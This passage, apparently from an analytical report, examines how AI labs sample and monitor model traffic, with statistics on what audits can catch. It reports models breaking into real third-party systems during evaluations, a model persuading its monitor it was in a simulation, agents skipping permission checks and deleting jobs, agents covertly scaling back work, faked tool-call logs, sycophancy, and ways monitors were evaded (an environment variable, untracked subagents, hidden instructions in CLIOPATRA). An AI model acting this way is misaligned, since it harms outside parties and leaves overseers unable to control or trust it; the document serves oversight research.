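The office of US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic in a follow-up letter whether it could affirm that these three incidents were the only ones. In August, while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, the company found runs that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages. An inexpensive search for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

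The January break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the others for about three, although evidence of both was in the company's own logs.

### Which incidents fell on the 0.2% surface

After the break-ins, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). ai.rud.is asserts that all the incidents behind this change happened on the surface that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%.

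Anthropic's account partly supports this. In its August post on alignment and security, it conceded that its earlier monitoring work had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all", and that it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of the transcripts. But the post doesn't give the sample size, and there are reasons to doubt that 0.2% applies to every incident.

One reason is that, according to ai.rud.is, a different test was the main cause of the higher rating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a single challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July, deliberately giving the models internet access. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Because AISI ran the test itself and Anthropic hadn't yet seen the transcripts when it published its report, a table of internal sampling rates probably doesn't apply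 to this traffic. The rates can't apply to the January incident either, because the model under test was an early version of the one that now serves as a monitor.

The models in the July disclosures wrote out their reasoning and used tools, so if their runs counted as ordinary internal traffic, the completion-only monitor should have checked 5% of their completions, according to the table of rates. For one Opus 4.7 run with more than 1,800 actions, that would have been about 90 completions. Either the monitor didn't cover evaluations, or it checked part of an attack and nobody learned of it. The safest conclusion is that Anthropic reviewed these evaluations lightly. The 0.2% figure comes only from ai.rud.is and could apply to three of the incidents at most.

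### What a 0.2% sample can catch

If a monitor examines each action with a probability of 0.2%, and the draws are independent, the chance that it examines at least one of k harmful actions is

1 − (1 − 0.002)ᵏ

For 100 harmful actions, this chance is about 18%, and it reaches 50% at about 346 actions. The monitor must also recognise a harmful action when it reads one, so the last two columns of the table multiply the 0.2% by the share of harmful actions that it would flag.

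| Harmful actions | Monitor reads at least one | Reads and flags at least one, if it flags 50% | Reads and flags at least one, if it flags 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 18% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 346 | 50% | 29% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 63% | 2% |

These figures suggest that a light sample would eventually catch a persistent attacker, but they hold only if actions are sampled independently, which is often not the case within a single run. If the sampler keeps or discards whole runs, 1,000 harmful actions in one run count as a single draw, and the chance of reading any of them is 0.2%, not 86%. The internal research model took 474 actions between starting to attack its target's neighbours and backing away from a real company. A sampler that drew actions one at a time would have had a 61% chance of picking at least one of those. The description that thezvi quotes refers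 to samples of "prompts and completions", which suggests individual calls but doesn't rule out sampling by whole run.

When an operator samples whole runs, its chance of finding a problem depends partly on how many runs contain it. In Anthropic's first review, six of the 141,006 runs involved break-ins. A random sample of 0.2% of the runs would have had about a 1% chance of including any of the six. For a 50% chance, the company would have had to examine 11% of the runs, or more than 15,000.

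Sampling individual calls has an advantage if the monitor sees the prompt, because the prompt for a harmless late step may include a record of earlier harmful steps. The monitor must still detect those steps in a very long transcript, and the evidence on long inputs gives reason to doubt that it will.

The monitor's mistakes are also related to each other. If the model gives a misleading description of its situation early in a run, and that description stays in view, the monitor may misjudge every later action for the same reason. Something like this would have happened in the Mythos 5 incident.

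### A monitor that believed the model

For its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic replayed three of the incidents through part of its offline monitoring system, a first-stage monitor based on Opus 4.8 followed by a filter. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

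It is uncertain whether Mythos 5 believed its own explanation. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then reasoned its way out of this objection, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as a sign that they were staged. Researchers reran the model from points in the transcript with clearer evidence that its surroundings were real. In these reruns, it more often acknowledged that it might do harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

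Hiding the reasoning from the monitor isn't a general solution. In the internal research model's run, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it. The monitor flagged none of the user's messages, tool calls or results, perhaps because they looked like those of a normal exercise. It did best on Opus 4.7, flagging about half of the model's actions during the attack. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and act on either alarm, though this would cost more and produce more false alarms.

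Stratification helped the break-ins go unnoticed, but their causes were an open internet connection and models that would carry out attacks. Anthropic admits that an evaluation containing only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk, and this mistaken category helps explain why it reviewed the transcripts so lightly. Closer review would probably have exposed the Opus 4.7 attacks months earlier. For Mythos 5, even a 100% sampling rate might have made little difference with the monitor Anthropic tested.

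Offline review would also have come too late to interrupt a run, because it would have started only after the run ended. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, long enough for a live monitor to interrupt one.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and judge their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons didn't run on any of this traffic. About 50,000 people had access during that time and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that most of these people could hold open-ended conversations rather than just rate fixed answers. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often with screening that Anthropic later judged inadequate.

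The cause was a setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so no suspicious conversation reached a reviewer. The transcripts were kept, but nothing in them showed which ones deserved attention.

The gap also affected Anthropic's account of its own safety. The contents list of its February 2026 Risk Report includes sections on monitoring employees' use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and on checking proposed code changes. The report didn't assess the feedback platforms, and Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

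After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. These were the results:

| Source of the transcript | Transcripts flagged as high-risk |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 |
| Contractors attacking the model on purpose, as part of their job | 378 |
| Other contractors | 62 |
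| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 transcripts in the third row, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from deliberate attacks. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations had both harmless and harmful uses.

This is fairly reassuring about the conversations that Sonnet 5 flagged, but less so about those it didn't. The published account mentions no human check of unflagged transcripts, so verification bias applies here too. Reading a random sample of those transcripts would have helped little. If 100 of the 133 million exchanges had contained serious misuse that Sonnet 5 missed, a random sample of 10,000 would have had less than a 1% chance of including one. The deliberate attacks are a better test, because Anthropic could check how many contained harmful requests and what share Sonnet 5 flagged.

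Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it thinks an attacker would need help over weeks. Thezvi disagrees with that reasoning, arguing that someone who has solved all but one of the problems in making a weapon might need only one good answer. He still accepts the company's overall rating of biological risk as low.

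Stratification caused the miss more directly in this incident than in any of the others. A setting classed contractors' traffic as internal, so checks designed for outsiders stopped, although nobody had decided to sample contractors at a low rate. The setting also suppressed the flags, so the surface would have looked free of problems to anyone who counted them. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us".

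Another failure on the same platforms was found in April 2026. According to The Next Web, a few workers at outside data-labelling firms obtained an API key through a security flaw and used it to reach models that their work didn't involve. One was Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip rather than its own monitoring, and cut off access within 90 minutes. Nobody took customer data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

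### An agent without a log and a notebook nobody read

The Risk Report also describes a case in which Anthropic neither logged an employee's AI use nor monitored it offline. According to ai.rud.is, the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. One of these deleted a large number of jobs, and the damage drew people's attention.

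Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no record to check this against. Sampling more of the logged traffic would not have helped, because the agent's actions weren't logged. The missing log didn't cause the deletion, which was too conspicuous to stay hidden for long, but without it the company can't explain what happened or tell carelessness from something worse. If the agent had copied files instead of deleting jobs, there might have been no visible sign of it.

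In another case, the agents' decisions were recorded, but people were watching automated scores instead. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk report, describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a notebook while searching for training data that looks harmless but makes a model misaligned. One agent became uneasy about inventing ways past safety monitoring and wrote in the notebook that it would only refine existing methods. Other agents then did the same. The scores continued to look normal. Three days later, a person wondered why progress was slow and read the notebook.

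Thezvi blames the process more than the model, arguing that Claude should have been free to refuse openly. Either way, the researchers had relied on scores that couldn't show a refusal. This case only illustrates the risk, since no classifier had sorted the notebook into a routine stratum. But the researchers had in effect monitored the scores and treated the notebook as background, and reading a few entries each day might have revealed the problem sooner.

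### What Anthropic changed

After the break-ins, Anthropic focused more on preventing and interrupting harmful actions than on raising sampling rates. It paused cybersecurity evaluations and built a classifier that detects unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's later tests, the new monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents.

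The company already had classifiers that would have blocked the three main incidents, but it didn't use them in these evaluations because they also flag normal exercises. In each transcript, they flagged more than 40% of the turns, including many from before the model had reached the internet. Every request in these evaluations is an instruction to attack something, so a classifier that looks for attacks can't separate the edge cases from the routine ones. The new classifier comes closer to testing the useful distinction, which is whether the target is real.

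A Claude Code classifier that stops risky actions by agents would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the classifier had followed its instructions not to block intended capture-the-flag activity, and that the internal research model's run looked unusually like a regular exercise.

Anthropic also asked the organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, check that the exercise can be solved, and have a monitor follow each run. It asked that prompts tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is none. This is safer because a model that finds a working connection still knows that it shouldn't use it.

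In a risk document from before the summer, Anthropic said it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring. By September, the company reported that offline monitoring covered nearly all internal use of agents, and it had added a classifier to its internal API traffic with instructions aimed at incidents like these. In the long term, it plans to have "eyes on everything", logging all critical AI development and using AI systems to analyse the logs.

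As of the Risk Report, offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of the most sensitive clusters, although new controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping permission checks. The August post on remedies doesn't give sampling rates for the wider coverage, so covering nearly all agent use could still mean reading only a small share of it. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends the simpler precaution of ensuring that no setting that turns off a safeguard can also turn off its log, and the contractor case supports this.

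### Failures in plain view

Other failures have been common enough in ordinary traffic that any random sample would have included them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. Users noticed almost immediately, and the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) describes how OpenAI's checks failed to catch sycophancy in a model update. The update did well on automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. OpenAI later said it thought a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check.

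Stratification did not contribute to this failure. Reviewers who read 10,000 random conversations would have seen plenty of flattery, but without an instruction to look for it they might have marked the replies as friendly and helpful. The sampling rate determines how many failures reviewers see, but whether they recognise them depends on how the operator defines failure. User feedback was misleading here because people often enjoy praise.

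The bugs that affected Claude in August and September 2025 were harder to see. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that run Claude. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a different context length. It initially affected 0.8% of the model's requests, but the share rose after a routine change on 29 August and reached 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

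Anthropic wrote that its evaluations hadn't captured the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports confusing. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't easily examine examples of the problem.

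A small fault of this kind is hard to detect in an overall average. As a hypothetical example, suppose 5% of answers are normally unsatisfactory, and the share rises to 20% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go there, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.12%. A daily sample of 10,000 answers has a standard error of about 0.22 percentage points, so that change would be too small to detect. If 16% of requests went there, the overall rate would be 7.4%, and one day's sample would show the increase clearly.

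The operator could have found the smaller fault by dividing the same sample by server. About 80 of the 10,000 answers would have come from the wrong servers, and about 16 of those would have been unsatisfactory, instead of the expected four. Stratification didn't cause this miss, and stratifying by how the system handled requests, as well as by what they said, could have helped prevent it.

### Tumbler Ridge

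OpenAI's triage worked in the case of the Tumbler Ridge shootings. Its system flagged the account, and reviewers read the conversations and banned the user but decided not to tell the police.

A higher sampling rate would not have changed that decision. The account was already in the most closely watched part of the traffic, and the error, if it was one given what the reviewers knew, came after the monitoring had worked as intended. The decision to refer someone to the police is another classification with a threshold, and it can also miss cases. Its recall is especially hard to measure because the operator rarely learns what happened to the people it banned but didn't report.

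## Finding what the routine stratum hides

In several of these cases, the evidence was in a company's own logs, but nobody read it until a break-in or a tip gave them a reason to. An operator can also search the routine stratum without waiting for a reason. The methods for doing so differ in cost and in the kinds of failure they can find. Unlike most of the others, the random audit can also measure how many failures there are.

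### Random audits

Reviewers in a random audit should not see the conversations' risk scores, because they may read less carefully if they know a conversation scored low.

Suppose the operator of the invented deployment moves 1,000 of its 10,000 daily reviews to the routine stratum, where 400 of the 950,000 conversations are failures. The reviewers find an average of 0.42 failures a day, and none on about 66% of days. At three minutes each, the reviews take 50 hours, or a day's work for about six people. The same number of reviews in the edge stratum would have found 12 failures a day. A manager who judges the audit by how many failures it finds will soon want to cancel it.

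One day of reviews without a failure is weak evidence that the routine stratum is safe. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that 1,000 random conversations contain no failure is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. More generally, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n reviews without a failure. A single day without failures therefore can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, which would mean 2,850 failures a day in the routine stratum, seven times the true number.

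The results become useful as they accumulate. In 30 days, reviewers read 30,000 routine conversations and find about 13 failures, which scales to 13/30,000 × 950,000, or about 410 a day. With 600 failures a day in the edge stratum, the triage classifier's estimated recall is 600/1,010, or 59%, close to the true 60%. The estimate will usually be less accurate. For a count of 13, the 95% interval for the true average is about 7 to 22, which corresponds to 220 to 700 routine failures a day and a recall of 73% to 46%. An operator who looked only at the edge stratum would calculate a recall of 100%, far above even the top of that range.

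How quickly an audit exposes a particular blind spot depends on how common the failure is:

| Failures of one kind in the routine stratum, per day | Chance that a 30-day audit finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 50 | 79% |
| 95 | 95% |
| 500 | Almost 100% |

Within days, the operator would find the home canning failure, which happens 500 times a day. A failure that happens once a day would take more than two and a half years to find, on average, so the operator needs another method for serious failures that are this rare.

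A language model can read the conversations at lower cost if people recheck the ones it flags. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would flag a little over 40 conversations a month, including the real failures it catches, and people could recheck them in a couple of hours. To correct for the failures it misses, people would also have to reread some of the conversations it passed.

Some online platforms already run audits like this. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) reports that Snapchat takes daily random samples to estimate how much of what users see breaks its rules. YouTube has people review random samples to estimate how many violations its automated systems have missed.

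### Grouping conversations by subject

An analyst can look over far more traffic if a program first sorts it into groups of similar conversations. Anthropic introduced a tool for this, Clio, in December 2024 (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for. An encoder and the k-means algorithm then group similar descriptions. A larger model reads samples from each group, along with contrasting samples from other groups, and writes a title and a two-sentence summary. The tool then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start at "writing" and work down to a group about mass-produced text for search engines.

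Running Clio over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so at that price the hypothetical deployment could process a day's traffic for about $490. In a test on 19,476 artificial chats with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category.

Anthropic used Clio to check its safety classifiers. It took a random sample of conversations, including ones the classifiers had not flagged, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. For each group of conversations, analysts then compared the average rating with the share the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the analysts looked at the groups where they differed.

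Groups of conversations with many flags but low concern pointed to false alarms. The classifiers were flagging programming questions related to security, the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and advice on résumés, possibly because résumés are full of personal details. The classifiers also seemed to miss conversations in groups with high concern but few flags. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

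This comparison can reveal a misjudged category that no one thought to list. A sample of 100,000 conversations from the invented deployment would include about 500 on home canning, probably enough to form a group. An analyst who saw that none of the conversations in that group were flagged might wonder whether anyone had checked the advice, even if the model that rated the conversations had detected no problems.

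Without that human curiosity, the method depends on the rating model, which may make the same mistakes as the classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues found its ratings reliable in tests and treated them as the truth. But they warn that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for finding rare ones. A failure that happens ten times a day would appear about once in the sample and be hidden in a larger group.

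Anthropic followed Clio with a method that examines one user at a time. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how a model condenses each interaction to a few hundred tokens, then reads hundreds of these summaries together and reports on what the user has been doing. Because it reads the summaries together, the model can detect click fraud, in which each click looks like ordinary software testing. The researchers gave the model a list of known harms but also instructed it to flag anything else overtly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, a harm that wasn't on the list.

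Staff who compared the first-stage summaries with the originals rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough. The later check of the reports is less convincing because reviewers opened the underlying conversations only if they agreed that the report suggested a violation. The check would therefore have missed a report that wrongly described a user as harmless, which is verification bias again, this time at the level of reports.

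### The privacy of grouped conversations

For general research on how people use Claude, Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts, and a model removes summaries that contain private information. Anthropic turns both protections off when it uses Clio to look for misuse, because it needs to trace groups back to accounts. A small number of authorised staff can see those results.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, showed that even the full protections can fail by attacking a local copy of Clio using invented medical conversations. The attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and submits fake chats with those details so that Clio groups them with the target's chat. There is one fewer fake chat than the minimum group size, so the group survives only if the target's chat joins it. Instructions hidden in the fake chats then get the summarising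 model to reveal the target's illness. The attack recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, almost without error, but succeeded less often when the dataset was large.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to some outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which three research groups ran their own studies with it. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists the groups as METR and laboratories at Stanford and Oxford. An outside privacy audit of the pilot failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider an attacker who plants conversations, and that letting in outside researchers gives more people a motive to attempt such an attack.

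*Urania* (2025) offers a stronger privacy guarantee than Clio's by using differential privacy, which mathematically ensures that the published result would be almost the same without any single conversation. But a result that barely depends on any one conversation can't reveal a failure that happened only once. A user could also hide instructions in a harmful conversation to try to make the monitoring model describe it as harmless.

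### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them and releasing them, then counting the marks in a second catch. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) applies the same reasoning, called capture–recapture, to two authors who search separately for papers to include in a survey. An operator can apply it to two detectors. If their finds are independent, the share of the second detector's finds that the first also caught is an estimate of the first one's recall. When the detectors find n₁ and n₂ failures and have m in common,

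estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

This is the Lincoln–Petersen formula. The Chapman version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, works better when the counts are small.

Suppose a monitor reads the invented deployment's whole edge stratum and catches all 600 failures in it. A second detector, perhaps a language model with different instructions, reads all the traffic and catches 300 failures, of which 240 are in the edge stratum. People have confirmed every one. The formula gives 600 × 300 / 240, or 750 failures, and the Chapman version gives almost the same number, but the deployment actually has 1,000 failures.

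Together, the two detectors have found 660 different failures, so the operator would think 90 remained when there were 340. The operator would also put the triage classifier's recall at 240/300, or 80%, when it is actually 60%.

The estimate is too low because the detectors' errors are correlated. The second detector catches 40% of the failures in the edge stratum but only 15% of those in the routine stratum. Independent detectors would have caught 180 of the same failures, and the formula would have given 1,000. The correlation here is about 0.27, close to the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured between probes, so an error of this size is realistic.

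If the second detector mostly finds what the first one misses, the formula overestimates the number of failures. With an overlap of 120, it would give 1,500. Uncorrected false alarms also raise the estimate. *“Not Used Elsewhere” Is Not “Unused” in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which tests the method on links within a computer-checked proof, describes how errors in reading animals' DNA create "ghost" individuals that nobody ever catches again, so ecologists overestimate the population. If nobody had checked the second detector's flags, and 60 false alarms in the routine stratum had brought its total to 360, the operator would have estimated 900 failures, which is closer to the truth only because two errors partly cancelled out.

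The remedy is to make one of the two catches random. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) combines voluntary disease testing, which reaches some people much more than others, with a small random sample, which is independent of who volunteered. In simulations with 200 people, 10% of them infected, estimates from a random sample of 60 had a standard deviation of 9.0 cases. Adding the voluntary tests reduced the standard deviation to 7.7, and the average estimate stayed at the true value of 20 cases.

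An operator who audits the routine stratum at random and monitors the edge stratum closely is already doing much the same thing. A second non-random detector is still worth running if the operator has the resources, because it caught 60 failures that the first missed. But the overlap between the two detectors is weak evidence that few failures remain.

### Planted test cases

Operators can also measure recall on failures they created themselves. They write conversations or agent transcripts that contain a known failure, insert them into the traffic and count how many the monitoring catches. Other industries do this routinely. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites the US Transportation Security Administration, which projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results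 the regulator knows and the laboratory doesn't. The paper, from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, proposes that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout their agents' work.

The result depends heavily on where the cases enter the system and where the operator counts them. Here is an example with 1,000 planted cases and invented rates:

| Stage | Share that continues | Cases left |
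|---|---|---|
| Triage classifier sends the case to the edge stratum | 60% | 600 |
| Monitor flags it | 80% | 480 |
| Automated filter keeps the flag | 50% | 240 |
| Human reviewer escalates it | 90% | 216 |

An operator who gave the cases directly to the monitor could truthfully report a detection rate of 80%, even though the whole system catches fewer than 22% of them. This test also skips the triage classifier, where blind spots arise.

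*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 research summary from GovAI, finds this problem in current reporting. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about their offline monitoring. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but not how many of those attacks pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. The difference could be large, because Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts for every 50 or so that people read, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

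GovAI asks companies to report how much of their models' output they monitor in each type of deployment, because a single overall figure can hide a channel with no monitoring. It also asks for the share of planted attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. Companies should arguably measure that delay until someone stops the attack. In an OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

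GovAI's last recommendation, that planted attacks should resemble real ones, is the hardest to follow because operators can plant only the failures they imagine. Before the canning update, hardly anyone would have thought to write a test about green beans, and a perfect score on a thousand planted cyberattacks would not have helped operators find that failure. Pistillo and colleagues add that these tests probably overstate detection, because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

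Asking someone to evade the monitoring can reveal problems that a fixed set of test cases would miss. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring. The tester found that changing one environment variable, a setting on the user's computer, made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, which was then much less likely to be monitored. The monitoring also missed every call to a subagent, a helper that another agent starts. A planted transcript with the usual settings and no subagents would have gone to the right monitor and revealed neither problem.

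Real failures from random audits make good test cases too. After finding one bad answer about beans, the operator can write 50 variations about tomatoes, fish and jam to see how many the triage classifier would send to the edge stratum, without reading more user conversations. Staff have to label all planted cases in the log, or someone will eventually count them as real failures.

### Reports from users and staff

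Users sometimes notice failures that no classifier would, including kinds the operator never thought of, and reading their complaints takes little effort. Suppose users of the invented deployment send 500 complaints a day about routine conversations, and eight of them concern true failures. Reviewers would find about one failure in every 63 complaints, compared with one in 2,375 randomly chosen routine conversations.

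The number of complaints is a poor measure of the number of failures. Dobi and colleagues found that the prevalence of violations on Pinterest, measured from random samples, correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Users don't report failures they don't notice or don't mind, and rare violations produce too few reports to analyse. A drop in complaints could mean that the product has improved, that the report button has moved, or that users have given up.

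Employees' reports have similar gaps, but employees may know what the system was supposed to do. Someone who runs an agent every day can notice that it has started skipping a step. To get such reports, the operator needs to give employees a simple way to submit them and avoid punishing those whose own instructions caused the problem.

### Searching for confident errors

Besides collecting complaints from people who come across failures, operators can pay people to look for them. In *Beat the Machine*, first presented in 2011, Josh Attenberg, Panos Ipeirotis and Foster Provost asked online workers to find web pages that a classifier would misjudge, such as pages with hate speech that it would approve for advertisers. Workers earned more when the classifier was more confident in its mistake. Researchers call these confident mistakes unknown unknowns, because the classifier's score gives no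 warning of them. Mistakes on cases that the classifier scored as doubtful are known unknowns, which reviewers will find if they read the doubtful cases.

In the invented deployment, the operator could pay workers to produce conversations that contain a failure but get a very low risk score. Since the workers use test accounts, nobody has to read a customer's messages. These conversations prove that a failure is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens in real use. People also tend to repeat a trick that works, so the operator should pay mainly for new kinds of failure.

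Himabindu Lakkaraju, Ece Kamar and colleagues searched existing data instead, in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2017). Their example is a classifier trained only on black dogs and on cats of other colours, which confidently labels a white dog a cat. Their method groups confident predictions by similar features, has a person check some from each group, and checks more from groups where errors appear while still sampling the others. Gagan Bansal and Daniel Weld objected in 2018 that this rewards finding a hundred misclassified white dogs as much as finding a hundred different problems. They proposed scoring a search by how much of the data its discovered errors help to explain.

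Failures are rare, which limits what such a search can do for a chatbot. Suppose the operator divides the routine stratum into 190 groups of 5,000 conversations, and one group contains all the canning conversations. Reading 20 from each group takes 3,800 reviews and finds two canning failures on average, the same as 3,800 random reviews would. Grouping helps in the next round, when 200 more reviews in the group where those two appeared find about 20 failures and confirm the problem. If the operator grouped the conversations badly and spread canning across all 190 groups, no group would stand out for further review.

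### Redrawing the strata

Finding a failure is useful beyond that one case if the operator can identify similar conversations. In a month of audits at 1,000 reviews a day, reviewers would find about 16 canning failures. Two or three might be enough to notice the common subject, but they wouldn't establish the failure rate. Any handful of failures will also have something in common by chance, such as all happening in the evening. The operator should therefore draw a fresh random sample of canning conversations. If 20 out of 200 are failures, the rate is about 10%, and the subject clearly belongs in the edge stratum.

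| | Before canning moves | After canning moves |
|---|---|---|
| Edge conversations a day | 50,000 | 55,000 |
| Failures in the edge stratum | 600 | 1,100 |
| Failures in the routine stratum | 900 | 400 |
| Triage classifier's recall | 40% | 73% |
| Failures found per 10,000 edge reviews | 120 | 200 |

The last row will alarm anyone who doesn't know about the change, because reviewers find two thirds more failures even though users are no worse off than the day before. The operator should therefore record the date of every change to the strata and follow the weighted estimate for all traffic, which doesn't change when conversations move between strata.

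Engineers should also fix the advice about beans. Once they have, the failure rate in that group will fall, and the operator can return canning to the routine stratum to free reviewers for other subjects. If nobody removes categories, the edge stratum grows until it gets little more attention than the rest. The random audit has to continue throughout, because it covers the subjects that nobody has moved to the edge stratum.

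### What outside auditors could check

Outsiders currently have to trust an AI operator's account of its monitoring. For online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires independent audits. Under the accompanying rules, auditors must justify the size and method of their samples and minimise detection risk, the risk that they miss a relevant misstatement.

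Sekwenz and colleagues compared 19 reports from 2023 and found that their descriptions of sampling varied widely. They consider Snapchat's the best because it states a confidence level and a margin of error of 5%. Many others give no sample size. Even Snapchat's margin is hard to interpret without knowing what the 5% refers to. If it means five percentage points, about 385 random items are enough, but a violation rate of 0.1% would be much smaller than the margin. If it means 5% of the violation rate itself, estimating a rate of 0.1% would take about 1.5 million items.

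The accounting firm EY disclosed more about its sampling than most auditors did. It typically checked 25 items from populations of more than 250, and at least 15 more if it found an exception. That can be enough to test whether a company follows a procedure, such as replying to complaints, but it is far too few to find rare failures. After 25 clean items, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11%. In the invented deployment, a random sample of 25 conversations would include a failure in only one audit out of 40.

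An auditor of a stratified system could ask for the number of conversations, reviews and failures in each stratum, then recalculate the operator's estimates. The auditor could also check whether every conversation had some chance of review, and draw a separate random sample of the routine stratum so that the operator couldn't choose the conversations. Sekwenz and colleagues recommend that two people judge each item independently and that a team of experts settle disagreements.

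Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments for AI companies, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They warn that triage criteria may inadvertently send high-risk activity to weaker monitors. Evaluators could read those criteria, see which traffic is exempt, and run test agents through the live system to see where the agents' activity ends up. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting such evaluators. Companies change their monitoring often, so Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

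Such work is expensive, and it depends on how complete and accurate the records are. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, and the AI models that helped them analyse the material cost roughly $400,000 to run. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques for faking the record of their tool calls. An auditor should therefore compare the log with records the agents can't alter, such as network traffic or the computing time the company paid for.
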